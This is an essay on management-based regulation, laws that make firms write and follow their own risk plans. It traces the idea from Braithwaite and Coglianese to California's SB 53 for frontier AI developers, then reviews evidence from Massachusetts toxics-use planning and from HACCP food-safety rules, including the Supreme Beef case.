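# Laws that require AI companies to write and follow their own risk plans

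## How a law can make a company write its own safety rules

Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks, plan how to control them and carry out the plan. The law sets out roughly what the plan must cover but does not prescribe specific measures or results. California's SB 53 applies this approach to artificial intelligence. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document in which they state how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Whether a company can write effective safety rules for itself depends largely on what it stands to lose and who checks its work.

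### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a factory keeps a tank of toxic liquid beside a town, and the state wants fewer leaks. The state can pass a prescriptive standard, which names the measures a firm must take, such as fitting every tank with a second steel wall and a particular relief valve. It can pass a performance standard, which sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, such as a rule that no tank may lose more than ten kilograms a year. Or it can order the factory to work out how its own tank might fail, write a plan to prevent that, train its staff in the plan, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. Prescriptive and performance standards are both substantive standards because they set requirements for the tank or its leaks, which a duty to plan does not.

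*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulations by the stage of a firm's work they govern. A firm plans, then acts, then produces outputs, which include harms such as pollution and accidents as well as goods for sale. Prescriptive standards, which the paper calls "technology-based", govern the acting stage, and performance standards govern the outputs. Management-based regulation governs the planning stage, in the hope that better planning will improve the later stages. When the paper was written, Australian workplace law, American mine law and British railway law had already required firms to plan, and the approach seems to have arisen separately in each place.

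Each kind of substantive standard has a weakness. A compulsory second wall may be a waste of money for a small tank in open country and too little protection for an old one next to a school. It also gives engineers no reason to look for something better. A performance standard avoids both problems because each factory can find its own cheapest method, but it needs a result that somebody can measure. Sometimes that is easy, as in Coglianese and Lazer's example of carbon dioxide, which a regulator can calculate from what goes into a plant without putting a detector on the chimney.

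Rare accidents make safety much harder to judge. If a factory's tank has a 2% chance of a serious release each year, it will go ten years without one about 82% of the time. At 4% a year, it will still do so about 66% of the time, so an inspector who looks only at the accident record can barely tell the safer factory from one that is twice as dangerous.

Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where firms differ too widely for any single measure to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure either the results or anything that closely tracks them. Both conditions must hold. Firms may differ from one another at one moment, or the industry may change over time as its technology does, and either kind of variation makes a fixed measure a poor fit. Coglianese and Lazer do not rule out planning duties elsewhere. Requiring good management might sometimes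 achieve more than the available technology even in a uniform industry, and many laws add a few fixed limits to a general duty to plan.

The factory's engineers know more about its hazards than the inspector does, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. But this knowledge gives the factory no motive to spend money protecting its neighbours or to tell the inspector what it knows. Much of the article is about this gap between knowledge and motive.

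### The planning cycle

Planning duties usually follow the plan-do-check-act loop, also called the Deming cycle after the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. At the factory, "plan" means listing the ways the tank could fail, judging how likely and how bad each would be, and choosing controls. "Do" means fitting the controls and training people to use them. "Check" means testing valves, reading alarm logs and looking into near misses to see whether the controls work. "Act" means fixing the problems found and rewriting the plan, after which the loop starts again. Certified management systems that firms can adopt voluntarily, from ISO 14001 for the environment to ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, use the same loop.

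It is hard to decide how much of this loop the law should spell out. If the law asks only for "appropriate" procedures, neither the factory nor the inspector can say what would count as a breach, and a friendly inspector can interpret the vague wording in the factory's favour. A law that lists every step takes away the freedom that justified the approach. Some regulators deal with this by keeping the binding rule general and putting the detail in guidance that firms may depart from, but Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may come to treat the guidance as binding anyway.

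### Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation

Two decades before that article, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed something stricter. He reasoned that governments would never have enough inspectors, but large companies often did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, he found that three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when he was coming.

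Braithwaite (1982) argues in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that companies may be more capable than the state of regulating their conduct, but are not necessarily more willing. If self-regulation is purely voluntary, a firm will stop violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing. It will even stop a few profitable ones to teach employees to take the rules seriously. But it will commonly ignore its own inspectors' advice when following it would cost more than that.

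Under his scheme, which he called enforced self-regulation, the government would compel each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak, and citizens' groups could comment on the draft. The company would then set up its own inspection group, and government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that this group was independent and tough. If management overruled the group, the company's compliance director would have to report it to the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence in itself, just as if the legislature had written them.

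Parts of this scheme already existed, though Braithwaite knew of no industry that had all of it. Airlines proposed the altitudes and flight paths for a new route, and the aviation authority approved them and punished airlines that departed from them. American coal mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, which the federal mine safety agency had to approve. After a roof fall at the Vanhoose Coal Company killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite believed it was the only case in which an executive had gone to prison for breaking rules that a private firm wrote and the state approved.

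Braithwaite acknowledged the objection that companies have a long record of evading their duties and that their lawyers would study the draft rules more closely than any official could. He had no satisfactory answer, except that companies also exploit government-written rules and that complexity is the usual reason prosecutions fail. He thought short rules written for one firm would be no easier to evade than long ones written for everybody, but he left the question to be settled by evidence. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ayres and Braithwaite, included a revised and expanded version of the proposal.

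Meta-regulation, a looser term, means regulating how firms regulate themselves. The state checks a firm's internal controls and leaves individual acts to the firm. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe management-based regulation as making government a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

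The vocabulary overlaps a good deal. Coglianese and Lazer say that what they mean by management-based regulation resembles Braithwaite's idea, and Coglianese and Nash (2006) put his article and Parker's work of 2002 in a single literature on "management-based strategies", a phrase that also takes in programmes which merely encourage firms to plan. Still, the terms do pick out different things:

  * Under voluntary self-regulation the factory may write no rules for its tank, or write some and break them, and no regulator can punish it for either.

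  * Management-based regulation makes the planning compulsory. In its full form the factory must also do what it planned, though some laws stop at the writing. Nobody in government need approve the plan.

  * Enforced self-regulation adds that approval, turns the factory's text into something a court can enforce, and requires an internal inspection group with a line to the state.

  * Meta-regulation describes what the state looks at. Its inspector asks whether the factory's own auditors would have caught a faulty valve, and leaves the valve to them. It can go with approval of the plan or without it.

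One law can therefore be all of the last three at once. Braithwaite's full scheme would be.

### What a duty to plan changes, and what it does not

Requiring a factory to write a safety plan might make it safer for a few reasons. Coglianese and Lazer emphasise the cost of finding improvements. A factory may never discover a repair that would save it money and protect the town, because the study needed to find it costs more than the factory expects to gain. Once the law makes the factory pay for the study, the factory can't recover that money, so it may as well act on what it learns. Managers also have limited attention, and a compulsory plan may direct some of it to safety. Braithwaite adds that people follow rules more willingly when they helped write them, and cites research on organisations.

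Suppose the factory could install a better alarm, build a second wall or switch to a less toxic liquid. Each measure would cut the expected harm from leaks by $10 million, and their effects add up. The factory itself bears $2 million of each $10 million in harm, through damaged equipment, lawsuits and lost trade, and the town bears the rest.

| Measure | Cost ($m) | Harm prevented ($m) | Factory's share of that harm ($m) | Factory's gain or loss ($m) | Gain to everyone together ($m) |
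|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better alarm | 1 | 10 | 2 | +1 | +9 |
| Second wall | 3 | 10 | 2 | −1 | +7 |
| Less toxic liquid | 8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | +2 |

The alarm, the wall and the safer liquid are all worth adopting for the factory and town taken together, and would bring a combined net gain of $18 million. The factory does not know about any of them yet. If the study that would find them costs $1.5 million, and the most the factory could hope to gain is $1 million from the alarm, it will not commission the study. A law that requires only the study gets the alarm installed, which achieves half of the available gain even though the law never mentions alarms. The factory still will not build the wall or switch to the safer liquid.

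If the law also requires the factory to carry out whatever its plan contains, the factory ends up $6 million worse off if it writes down all three measures and $1 million better off if it writes down only the alarm. It therefore has a $7 million incentive to leave out the other two. The town gets the alarm, as it did without this requirement, but the other two measures may now never be written down. Coglianese and Lazer argue that firms that must implement their plans will tend to plan for their own lowest cost and hide findings that would be good for the public but expensive for them.

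A duty to implement can leave the public worse off than no law if it applies only to firms that choose to plan. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, which makes planning worth $100,000 on average. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something useful only to the public, and the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, planning would lose the firm $100,000 on average. The firm stops planning, and the public loses even the improvements the firm would have made for its own benefit.

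Suppose next that the regulator can reject the plan. It sends back the alarm-only version and asks for the wall and the safer liquid. The factory will submit a full plan only if it cannot run without an approved one, or if doing so would cost it more than $7 million in expected penalties. The regulator then has to enforce the plan, because the factory would still save $1 million by skipping the wall and $6 million by skipping the safer liquid. If inspectors catch one such breach in ten, the fine for not switching liquids has to exceed $60 million. Coglianese and Lazer model the expected penalty for failing to plan separately from the expected penalty for planning and then failing to act. They think the hardest case, where the state needs both, is probably the most common. Braithwaite had similarly suggested that the penalty for having no rules should be heavier than the penalty for breaking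 them.

The regulator's knowledge also limits how much good the power to reject a plan can do. An official who has seen second walls at other plants but has never heard of the safer liquid will refuse the alarm-only plan and accept one with an alarm and a wall, which brings in $16 million of the possible $18 million. An official who knows nothing about tanks will accept the alarm alone. So I think the approach works best when the official knows enough to spot what is missing from one factory's plan but not enough to draft a rule for every factory. Coglianese and Lazer end their article with a similar worry, that the conditions that make it hard to write fixed standards may also make it hard to say what good management is.

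The power to publish a plan affects a different column of the table. If neighbours, insurers and customers can read what the factory has promised, the factory may bear more of the harm it fails to prevent. If its share rises from $2 million to $4 million per measure, the second wall pays for itself, and the factory has reason to build it without an official asking.

Approval in advance costs the state money too. Coglianese and Lazer write that the regulator can approve every plan before the firm uses it, keep plans on file unread, or look at them during an inspection or after an accident. The state can't afford approval in advance where each official has many sites to cover. Braithwaite's figures for coal mines suggest that, where officials have fewer sites to cover, they could clear most plans for roofs, dust and ventilation in a couple of working days, while an unusual plan might take up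 to thirty.

### Does AI fit the two conditions?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI meets both conditions. On the first, AI systems differ in purpose, internal design, training method and data, and small changes in training can produce large changes in behaviour. On the second, they say that the harmful outputs of general-purpose models are often too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. In their metaphor, a guardrail is a fixed barrier along a known road, but AI travels along too many roads, which keep changing. A leash allows movement but needs a person holding the other end. They accept performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes, and they would allow a few fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to point a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. They also note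 that existing law uses the planning approach, notably Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

Much of the evidence offered for variety comes from comparing a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, social media feeds that showed a teenager material about suicide, and software that mislabelled photographs of Black people. These products are so different that one rulebook for all of them would be hopeless, but a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, covers a much smaller field. Variety between firms is a weak argument here, because very few firms build such models and a regulator could get to know each one, which a food inspector cannot do with every kitchen.

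Change over time is a better reason to have AI companies write their own rules. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also fairly stable, and frontier AI changes so quickly that a test or safeguard written into a statute could be out of date before the statute took effect. Measurement is also hard, mainly because a regulator can learn little from a long run without a disaster, as with the tank. Coglianese and Crum stress the number of harms to measure, which is less of an obstacle for a law aimed at a few catastrophic ones. Tests of what a model can do might serve as a substitute measure. If a test closely tracked a particular danger, there would be a strong case for a performance standard on that danger, whatever the case for the others.

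So frontier AI does fit the conditions, but on narrower grounds than the article gives. Because there are so few firms, regulators lack the usual excuse for not reading plans in advance, which is that there are too many of them. This weakens the case for leaving firms alone with their plans. But a frontier AI framework is far harder to judge than a plan for a mine roof, and having few firms to review does not mean the state has people able to do it. Coglianese and Crum mention regulator approval as one of the stronger leashes, suitable for systems with a bad record. They also warn that without continuing oversight firms may just "go through the motions". This is usually called paper compliance, which means having the required documents without changing what the firm does.

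### Five questions for any planning law

Laws that look alike on this general description can work very differently, and the factory example suggests what to ask of each.

  1. Who writes the plan? The case for planning duties rests on the firm's knowledge of its own plant. Braithwaite expected many firms to copy large blocks of text from one another or from a trade association's model, and a copied plan contains little of that knowledge.

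  2. Who sees it? The readers may be the regulator, the workers, the public, or nobody until after an accident. This affects how much of the harm the firm ends up paying for.

  3. Who judges it? An official may approve the plan beforehand or inspect it later. The law may instead call for a third-party audit, a check by an outside body that is neither the firm nor the state. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient, which leaves the regulator with two parties to watch.

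  4. Does it bind? In some places breaking the plan is an offence. In others the firm has done its duty once the plan exists.

  5. May the firm weaken it? A factory that has promised all three measures, and can amend its plan whenever it likes, saves $6 million by deleting the safer liquid on the day the bill arrives. A plan can bind a firm completely and still give way at exactly the point where it would have cost something.

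## State laws that require factories to plan cuts in toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires plants that use large amounts of certain chemicals to work out, every two years, how they could use less of them. It does not require them to use less, so it is close to the simplest version of the factory example, in which the factory only has to do the study. More than a dozen states had planning laws of this kind by the end of the 1990s. American manufacturers already had to report their toxic releases to a public database, so economists could compare plants that had to plan with plants that did not.

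### What Massachusetts requires

The Massachusetts act covers plants in certain industrial sectors that have at least ten full-time employees and use a listed chemical above a threshold amount, according to the *2023 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release*, a data summary from the state's Department of Environmental Protection. These plants must file a report and pay a fee every year, and plan again every two years, according to Massey (2007), *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*.

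For each chemical, the report gives the amount the plant made, processed or otherwise used, and the amounts that became by-product, left in the product, were released on site and were sent elsewhere as waste. The fee has a fixed part and a part for each chemical. It pays for training, grants and technical advice to companies, according to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. The institute, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, is one of three bodies that run the programme.

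For each chemical, the plan must explain what the plant uses it for and what that use costs. It must also list possible ways to use less, such as a different solvent, a redesigned process or better maintenance, and assess whether each is feasible and would pay for itself. The plant keeps the full plan on site and sends MassDEP a summary.

A certified planner has to sign the plan. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Toxics Use Reduction Planners* describes a "limited practice" planner, who may prepare and certify plans only for his or her own employer. Such a planner knows the plant well but also depends on it for a salary. The certification rules counter this dependence. Planners must renew their certificates through further training, and under the Massachusetts statute the department can revoke a certificate for fraud or gross negligence in certifying plans. Planners therefore risk their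 certificates if they sign worthless plans, but not if their employers file good plans and ignore them.

MassDEP can penalise a company for failing to file reports, develop plans or pay fees, but its list of offences does not include failing to carry out a planned measure. One of the act's stated purposes is to protect the competitive advantage of Massachusetts businesses, which helps explain why the legislature let them decide whether to carry out their plans.

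### Planning laws in other states

Oregon and California also passed planning laws in 1989, and Minnesota, Washington, New Jersey and Texas had followed by 1991. California's law focuses on hazardous waste, while the Massachusetts act starts earlier, with the chemicals that go into the production process.

The state laws also differ in what the public can see. In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, their final report on a federal research grant, Stavins and Miller count fourteen states that adopted mandatory planning during the 1990s and required plants to file public reports on their progress. Four states also made plants disclose each year how much of each toxic chemical they used.

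Bui and Kapon (2011) found eleven states with a statewide goal for cutting toxic releases or hazardous waste. Their study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, covered pollution prevention programmes of every kind, including many with no duty to plan. The goals ranged from 30% to 80% below some base year, and no state penalised missing them.

### What the Toxics Release Inventory counts

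The evidence on all these laws comes mainly from the Toxics Release Inventory, a database that Congress created in 1986 and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. Each year a manufacturing plant that handles enough of a listed chemical must report how many pounds of it went into the air, water and land. The list began with about 300 substances and grew to more than 600. Researchers usually add the pounds together, so a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a carcinogen.

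A plant must report a chemical if it makes or uses enough of it in a year, regardless of how much escapes. Archived EPA slides list the usual thresholds as 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways, such as a cleaning solvent. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent does not have to report it, even if all of it evaporates. EPA lowered the threshold to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and to 100 pounds for lead in 2001, but left it unchanged for most chemicals.

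Plants also report their own numbers, many of which are estimates. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, points out that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that expects a check may correct an old underestimate, which raises its reported releases even though its actual releases have not changed.

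Before-and-after figures from the inventory or the state's own reports should therefore be read with care. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Pathways to Efficiency* (2016) credits the programme with large cuts, reporting that toxic chemical use fell by 40% in the first decade and by another 23% between 2000 and 2012, while releases fell by 90% and then by another 73%. But reported releases also fell by more than 45% nationwide after 1986, though most states had no planning law. Some of the fall may also come from plant closures. Stavins and Miller found that in chlorine manufacturing, most of the shift to cleaner technology came from new plants opening and old ones shutting, and only a small part from existing plants converting.

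### Bennear's comparison

To separate the effect of planning laws from the general decline in toxic releases, Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in the fourteen states that had adopted such laws with plants in other states. She used the fall in releases at plants elsewhere to estimate what would have happened without a law. Her panel data (records of the same plants over several years) covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Because the method compares changes, a plant in a planning state does not look better merely because it was cleaner to begin with. Her analysis also accounted for the environmental attitudes of each state's residents, other regulations, and differences between plants and between the firms that owned them.

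She looked at three outcomes: the total pounds of toxic chemicals a plant released, its pollution prevention activities, and the number of chemicals it reported. Releases fell more at plants under planning laws, and these plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source, such as by changing a material or a process. Stavins and Miller, whose grant supported the work, wrote that regulated plants reduced releases "by 30% more", which could mean two things. If releases at other plants fell from 100,000 pounds to 80,000, a regulated plant that started at the same level would end at 74,000 pounds if its reduction was 30% larger, or at 50,000 if it was 30 percentage points larger. Even the smaller effect would be large for a law that requires only paperwork.

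The reporting thresholds could account for part of the difference. A planning law encourages plants to use less of a chemical, and a plant that cuts its solvent use from 11,000 pounds to 9,500 falls below the threshold and disappears from the data, so its releases appear to drop to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied this problem with Massachusetts records, which are unusually helpful because they cover use as well as releases. Massachusetts also invites plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why, and about a third do. She used these answers, and how close each plant had been to the threshold, to estimate which of the plants that gave no reason were still using the chemical.

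The effect on the totals can be large. For example, a plant might report 500 pounds of releases for each of two chemicals in 1992, then 495 pounds for one and nothing for the other in 1993 because its use of the second fell below the reporting threshold. Government agencies and most researchers would count 495 pounds for 1993, a fall of about half. If the plant still releases as much of the second chemical as before, the true total is 995 pounds, almost unchanged. Stavins and Miller report that this gap might explain up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts releases recorded in the federal inventory. They also found that ranking plants by reported releases could put them in the wrong quarter of the ranking 45% of the time.

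The thresholds apply in every state, and an error that is the same everywhere cancels out of Bennear's comparison, so this does not mean that 40% of her effect is false. Her estimate could still be too high if planning pushes more chemicals below the threshold than would otherwise fall there. If that had happened on a large scale, plants in planning states should also have reported fewer chemicals, but her abstract claims gains only for the other two outcomes. The problem may be worse in Massachusetts than in most states, because a plant that gets a chemical below the threshold there also avoids the fee for it.

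States that chose to pass these laws probably had voters who cared more about pollution, and perhaps stricter inspectors and companies that expected tougher rules, all of which could also have reduced releases. Bennear's controls for residents' attitudes and other regulation help, but some of these differences are hard to measure. Bui and Kapon offer a partial defence for prevention programmes in general. They note that 27 states had already acted by the time the first usable inventory data came out in October 1990, so those states could hardly have timed their programmes by the trend in reported releases. But politicians can know that their state has a pollution problem, or voters who care about pollution, without that data.

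### Studies that found less

Bui and Kapon's own estimate is smaller. They followed 6,486 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and left out chemicals whose reporting rules had changed. Average releases were 31% lower after a state adopted a prevention programme. After allowing for other influences, they attributed a cut of 11% to 15% in annual releases to the programmes. They found a significant effect only in states that had adopted programmes before the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

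Bui and Kapon's explanation for the apparent lack of benefit from programmes in the later states is that plants there had already picked up many of the ideas before the programmes began. Plants learned from others in the same industry, including those in other states, and this spillover was nearly twice as strong in the late-adopting states. If so, comparisons between states with and without planning laws, including Bennear's, understate what the laws did, because the comparison group benefited too.

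Their results do not test planning on its own, though, because the programmes they counted were technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, separated compulsory planning from other policies, and her result is the most damaging for planning laws. She studied plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1991 to 2001. Plants in states with compulsory planning adopted more prevention practices, but she concluded that neither planning nor reporting requirements were causing meaningful cuts in pollution.

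Bennear and Ramirez Harrington agree that planning laws lead plants to do more prevention work but disagree about whether less pollution follows. The difference may come from the plants they studied. A company in the S&P 500 probably had environmental engineers before any state told it to plan, so it would learn little from a compulsory study, while many of Bennear's 31,000 plants must have belonged to much smaller firms. However, Ramirez Harrington also found that planning did more for plants that already had experience of prevention, which fits this explanation badly. Alternatively, large companies may have taken up practices that looked good in public reports without changing much, and Ramirez Harrington suggests that planning and reporting favour practices that improve a firm's image. That would be a milder form of paper compliance, in which the firm changes what it does but not in ways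 that reduce pollution much.

Evaluations of the Massachusetts programme do little to settle this, because much of the work comes from the bodies that run it. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute's *Program Assessments* describes a 2009 review that drew on earlier studies and on a survey and interviews with companies and consultants, which the consulting firm Abt Associates carried out. Managers can say whether planning helped them, but not what they would have done without the law, which is what the comparisons between states are meant to estimate.

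### Which part of the law did the work?

The fourteen laws combined plans with public progress reports, so Bennear's estimate, even if right, does not isolate the effect of planning. Massachusetts also gave plants free expert advice and charged them a fee on each chemical. Stavins and Miller think the progress reports may matter because they let plants in an industry compare themselves with one another. A manager who sees that a competitor makes the same product with half the solvent has a reason to reconsider how much the plant uses. The chlorine study is weak evidence against giving publicity all the credit, since plants that had to report to the inventory were no more likely to switch to cleaner technology than plants that did not. But the study covered only one industry, and the switch was costly.

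None of this forced a Massachusetts plant to carry out an option in its plan, so whatever the act achieved there depended on managers deciding that a measure was worth doing. This fits Stavins and Miller's account, in which plants that can cut pollution cheaply do so once the plan has shown them how, while plants for which it is expensive do not, however carefully they plan. Stavins and Miller count this as an advantage because the cuts happen where they cost least. The factory in the earlier table would install the alarm but not the second wall, though it would have no reason to leave the wall out of its plan.

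The gains from planning may also shrink with repetition, because a plant finds the easy savings in its first study. Consistent with this, the state's figures imply that toxic chemical use fell by about 5% a year in the first decade and about 2% a year from 2000 to 2012, though changes in the state's industry could produce the same pattern. Since amendments in 2006, a plant that has completed an initial plan and two updates may instead prepare a plan to save other resources, such as energy or water, or adopt an environmental management system. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to reform the toxic use reduction act* (2021), a state senate bill, would have made plans due no more than once every six years unless a plant started using a new toxic chemical.

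A plant needs outside pressure to make cuts it would not choose for itself, and the statewide targets are the closest these laws come to applying that pressure. Ramirez Harrington found that numerical goals reduced toxic pollution only at plants that had already faced a high level of enforcement action.

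## Food safety plans in meat, seafood and juice plants

American food law requires plants that handle meat, seafood or juice to follow their own safety plans, whereas Massachusetts let a factory ignore its plan. The plants must use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which dates back to the early days of the space programme, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. For meat, the government also set a limit on bacteria in the finished product, and until a court ruling in 2001 it claimed the power to close a plant that kept exceeding the limit. The history of that limit gives some idea of how much a plan achieves without a test to back it up.

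### A plan for cooking beef patties

Tests on finished food easily miss rare contamination. If one patty in a thousand carries dangerous bacteria, a plant that tests sixty patties will find nothing about 94% of the time. HACCP therefore focuses on the steps where something could go wrong and on measurements a worker can take while the line is running.

NACMCF, a committee of experts that advises the federal food agencies, wrote the usual statement of the method, *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997). It has seven principles, and its worked example is a plant that makes frozen cooked beef patties. In the version below, the target of 155°F for 16 seconds comes from the committee's example, while the oven settings and the timing of the checks are hypothetical.

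| Principle | What the patty plant writes in its plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse the hazards | Raw ground beef may carry *E. coli* O157:H7 or *Salmonella*. |
| 2. Find the critical control points | The oven, because no later step in the plant kills bacteria. |
| 3. Set critical limits | The centre of each patty must reach 155°F for 16 seconds. This happens if the oven is at 350°F or more, the patty spends at least four minutes inside, and it is no more than half an inch thick. |
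| 4. Monitor | A thermometer records the oven temperature continuously. A worker checks belt speed and patty thickness every hour. |
| 5. Correct | If a reading breaks a limit, the worker stops the belt and sets aside every patty cooked since the last good reading. The plant recooks or destroys them and finds the cause. |
| 6. Verify | A supervisor reviews the log each day, and staff regularly test the thermometers and measure the centres of some patties. |
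| 7. Keep records | The plant files the readings, the corrections and the evidence for the limits. |

Measuring the temperature at the centre of a patty on a moving belt is awkward, so this plant controls the factors that determine it. Another plant might measure the patties' temperature as they leave the oven, and the committee accepts either approach. Each plant sets its own limits but needs scientific evidence that they work.

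Under HACCP, a firm has to write prescriptive standards for itself. If an oven log shows 335°F and the plan sets a minimum of 350°F, the failure is much harder to dispute than a breach of a duty to have "appropriate" procedures. The correction rule also gives the plant a commercial reason to check often. If a worker finds a thick batch at three o'clock and the last good reading was at two, the plant has to hold an hour's production. With checks every ten minutes, it would have to hold only about ten minutes' production.

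The oven limit does not control bacteria that reach the patties after cooking, for example from a dirty conveyor. Plants handle cleaning and pest control mostly through what the committee calls prerequisite programmes, which support the HACCP plan but are not part of it.

### The rules for seafood, juice and other foods

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required HACCP for seafood in 1995. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency that regulates meat and poultry, published its own HACCP rule on 25 July 1996, according to its *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021).

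Raw oysters exposed a weakness in the seafood rule, because they go through no cooking step like the patty oven. In the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critic of the rule claims that illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011 despite it, and calls HACCP for seafood mostly a waste of resources. Warmer water, more oyster eating or better reporting could also have raised the count, and people cook most seafood, so the figure is a poor test of the whole rule. Still, the lack of a cooking step is a real weakness, and it affects raw meat too.

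The juice rule followed an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 in 1996. The company that made the juice pleaded guilty to breaking food safety laws and faced a record fine of $1.5 million, according to the USDA economists Buzby and Crutchfield. In April 1998 FDA proposed HACCP and warning labels for juice. It published the final rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), in January 2001. Large firms had to comply by January 2002, small ones by January 2003 and very small ones by January 2004.

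Juice makers' plans must meet a performance standard set by the rule. They must cut the most resistant dangerous microbes 100,000-fold, so that a batch that starts with 100,000 of them in each glass ends with about one. The food processors' trade association noted, in a statement carried by Just Food, that firms would need pasteurisation or something equivalent to meet this standard. The association had urged FDA to require such treatment for all juice, which it thought would do more than HACCP alone.

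The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended the planning requirement to most other food factories that FDA regulates. They must write a hazard analysis and choose "preventive controls", a broader term than critical control points that also covers cleaning, allergens and suppliers. FDA calculated that its rule for these factories would have to prevent about 157,000 illnesses a year, or 17% of the illnesses it counted, to justify its cost. It did not forecast how many the rule would actually prevent.

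The best-known estimate of the effect of any of these rules is for juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used illness and outbreak records for 1998 to 2008 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Like Bennear, they compared the change under the rule with the change in a group it did not cover. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and its benefits compared well with its costs.

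Coglianese and Crum cite this result as evidence that planning rules reduce harm. However, the juice rule required the 100,000-fold cut as well as the plan, and a firm that installed a pasteuriser to meet that standard would have made its juice safer even without analysing any hazards. Warning labels and the publicity after 1996 may also have changed what firms sold and what people drank. Outbreaks are irregular, so one large outbreak in the few years before the rule could account for much of the difference. The study is good evidence for the combined measures, but it cannot isolate the plan's contribution.

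### How the meat rule joined a plan to a test

Under the 1996 rule, a meat plant writes its own HACCP plan and can use it without prior government approval. FSIS inspectors then check that the plan meets the regulation and that the plant follows it. Nobody can legally sell meat without the department's mark of inspection, so a plant has to stop if FSIS suspends inspection.

The rule also required FSIS to test the product for *Salmonella*. For each type of meat, FSIS based the passing mark on its estimate of how common the bacteria were nationally. For raw ground beef, this allowed 7.5% of samples to test positive. A plant that failed three series of tests in a row would lose inspection, and the regulation treated the third failure as "failure to maintain an adequate HACCP plan".

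The factory in the earlier example could get away with leaving the second wall out of its plan. A meat plant could also leave out an expensive step, but it would still have to pass the tests, and the inspector would not need to know which step was missing.

Soon after enforcement began, some plants with clean inspection records failed the tests, particularly in the South, according to the Dallas Observer's *Off the Killing Floor*.

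### Supreme Beef v. USDA

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef-grinding company, adopted its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing that November and found *Salmonella* in 47% of samples. The company described the improvements it had made and asked for more time. In a second series of tests, 20.8% of samples were positive, although Supreme said its own tests on parallel samples had found only 7.5%, just low enough to pass. FSIS postponed the third series because Supreme had promised to install a supply of very hot water on its cutting lines, but cancelled the postponement when it learned that the company was only considering it.

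The third series was also heading for failure when FSIS announced in October 1999 that it would suspend inspection. Supreme promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain how. It sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. A district court blocked the suspension and later struck down the standard.

The appeal, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), depended on how the Fifth Circuit read the word "rendered" in the Federal Meat Inspection Act. The act treats meat as adulterated, and so unfit for sale, if a plant held it in insanitary conditions by which it may have been "rendered injurious to health". The judges read "rendered" to mean that the harmful change must happen in the plant. Supreme Beef argued that its *Salmonella* had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought, and USDA did not dispute this. USDA also accepted that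 *Salmonella* did not by itself make raw meat adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills it.

USDA argued that the test was a proxy for whether a plant controlled bacteria properly. The judges answered that FSIS measured the meat leaving the plant without knowing how contaminated it had been on arrival. If one grinder buys beef with a contamination rate of 45% and sells it at 47%, while another buys at 1% and sells at 7%, the second has added more bacteria, but only the first fails. The Fifth Circuit held the standard invalid because "it regulates the procurement of raw materials".

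USDA's best reply was that a plant should match its controls to the meat it buys. HACCP is meant to work this way, since a grinder's hazard analysis should include the condition of its raw beef, and choosing a cleaner supplier may be its most effective control. But the judges were deciding what Congress had authorised. In an earlier case, a court had upheld a federal rule on heating smoked fish to control botulism, even though the spores came in with the fish. The judges distinguished that case because the heating happened inside the plant. FSIS could therefore still require a plan and regulate what a plant did to its meat, but it could not shut a grinder simply because too much of its finished beef tested positive.

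### Testing without the power to close a plant

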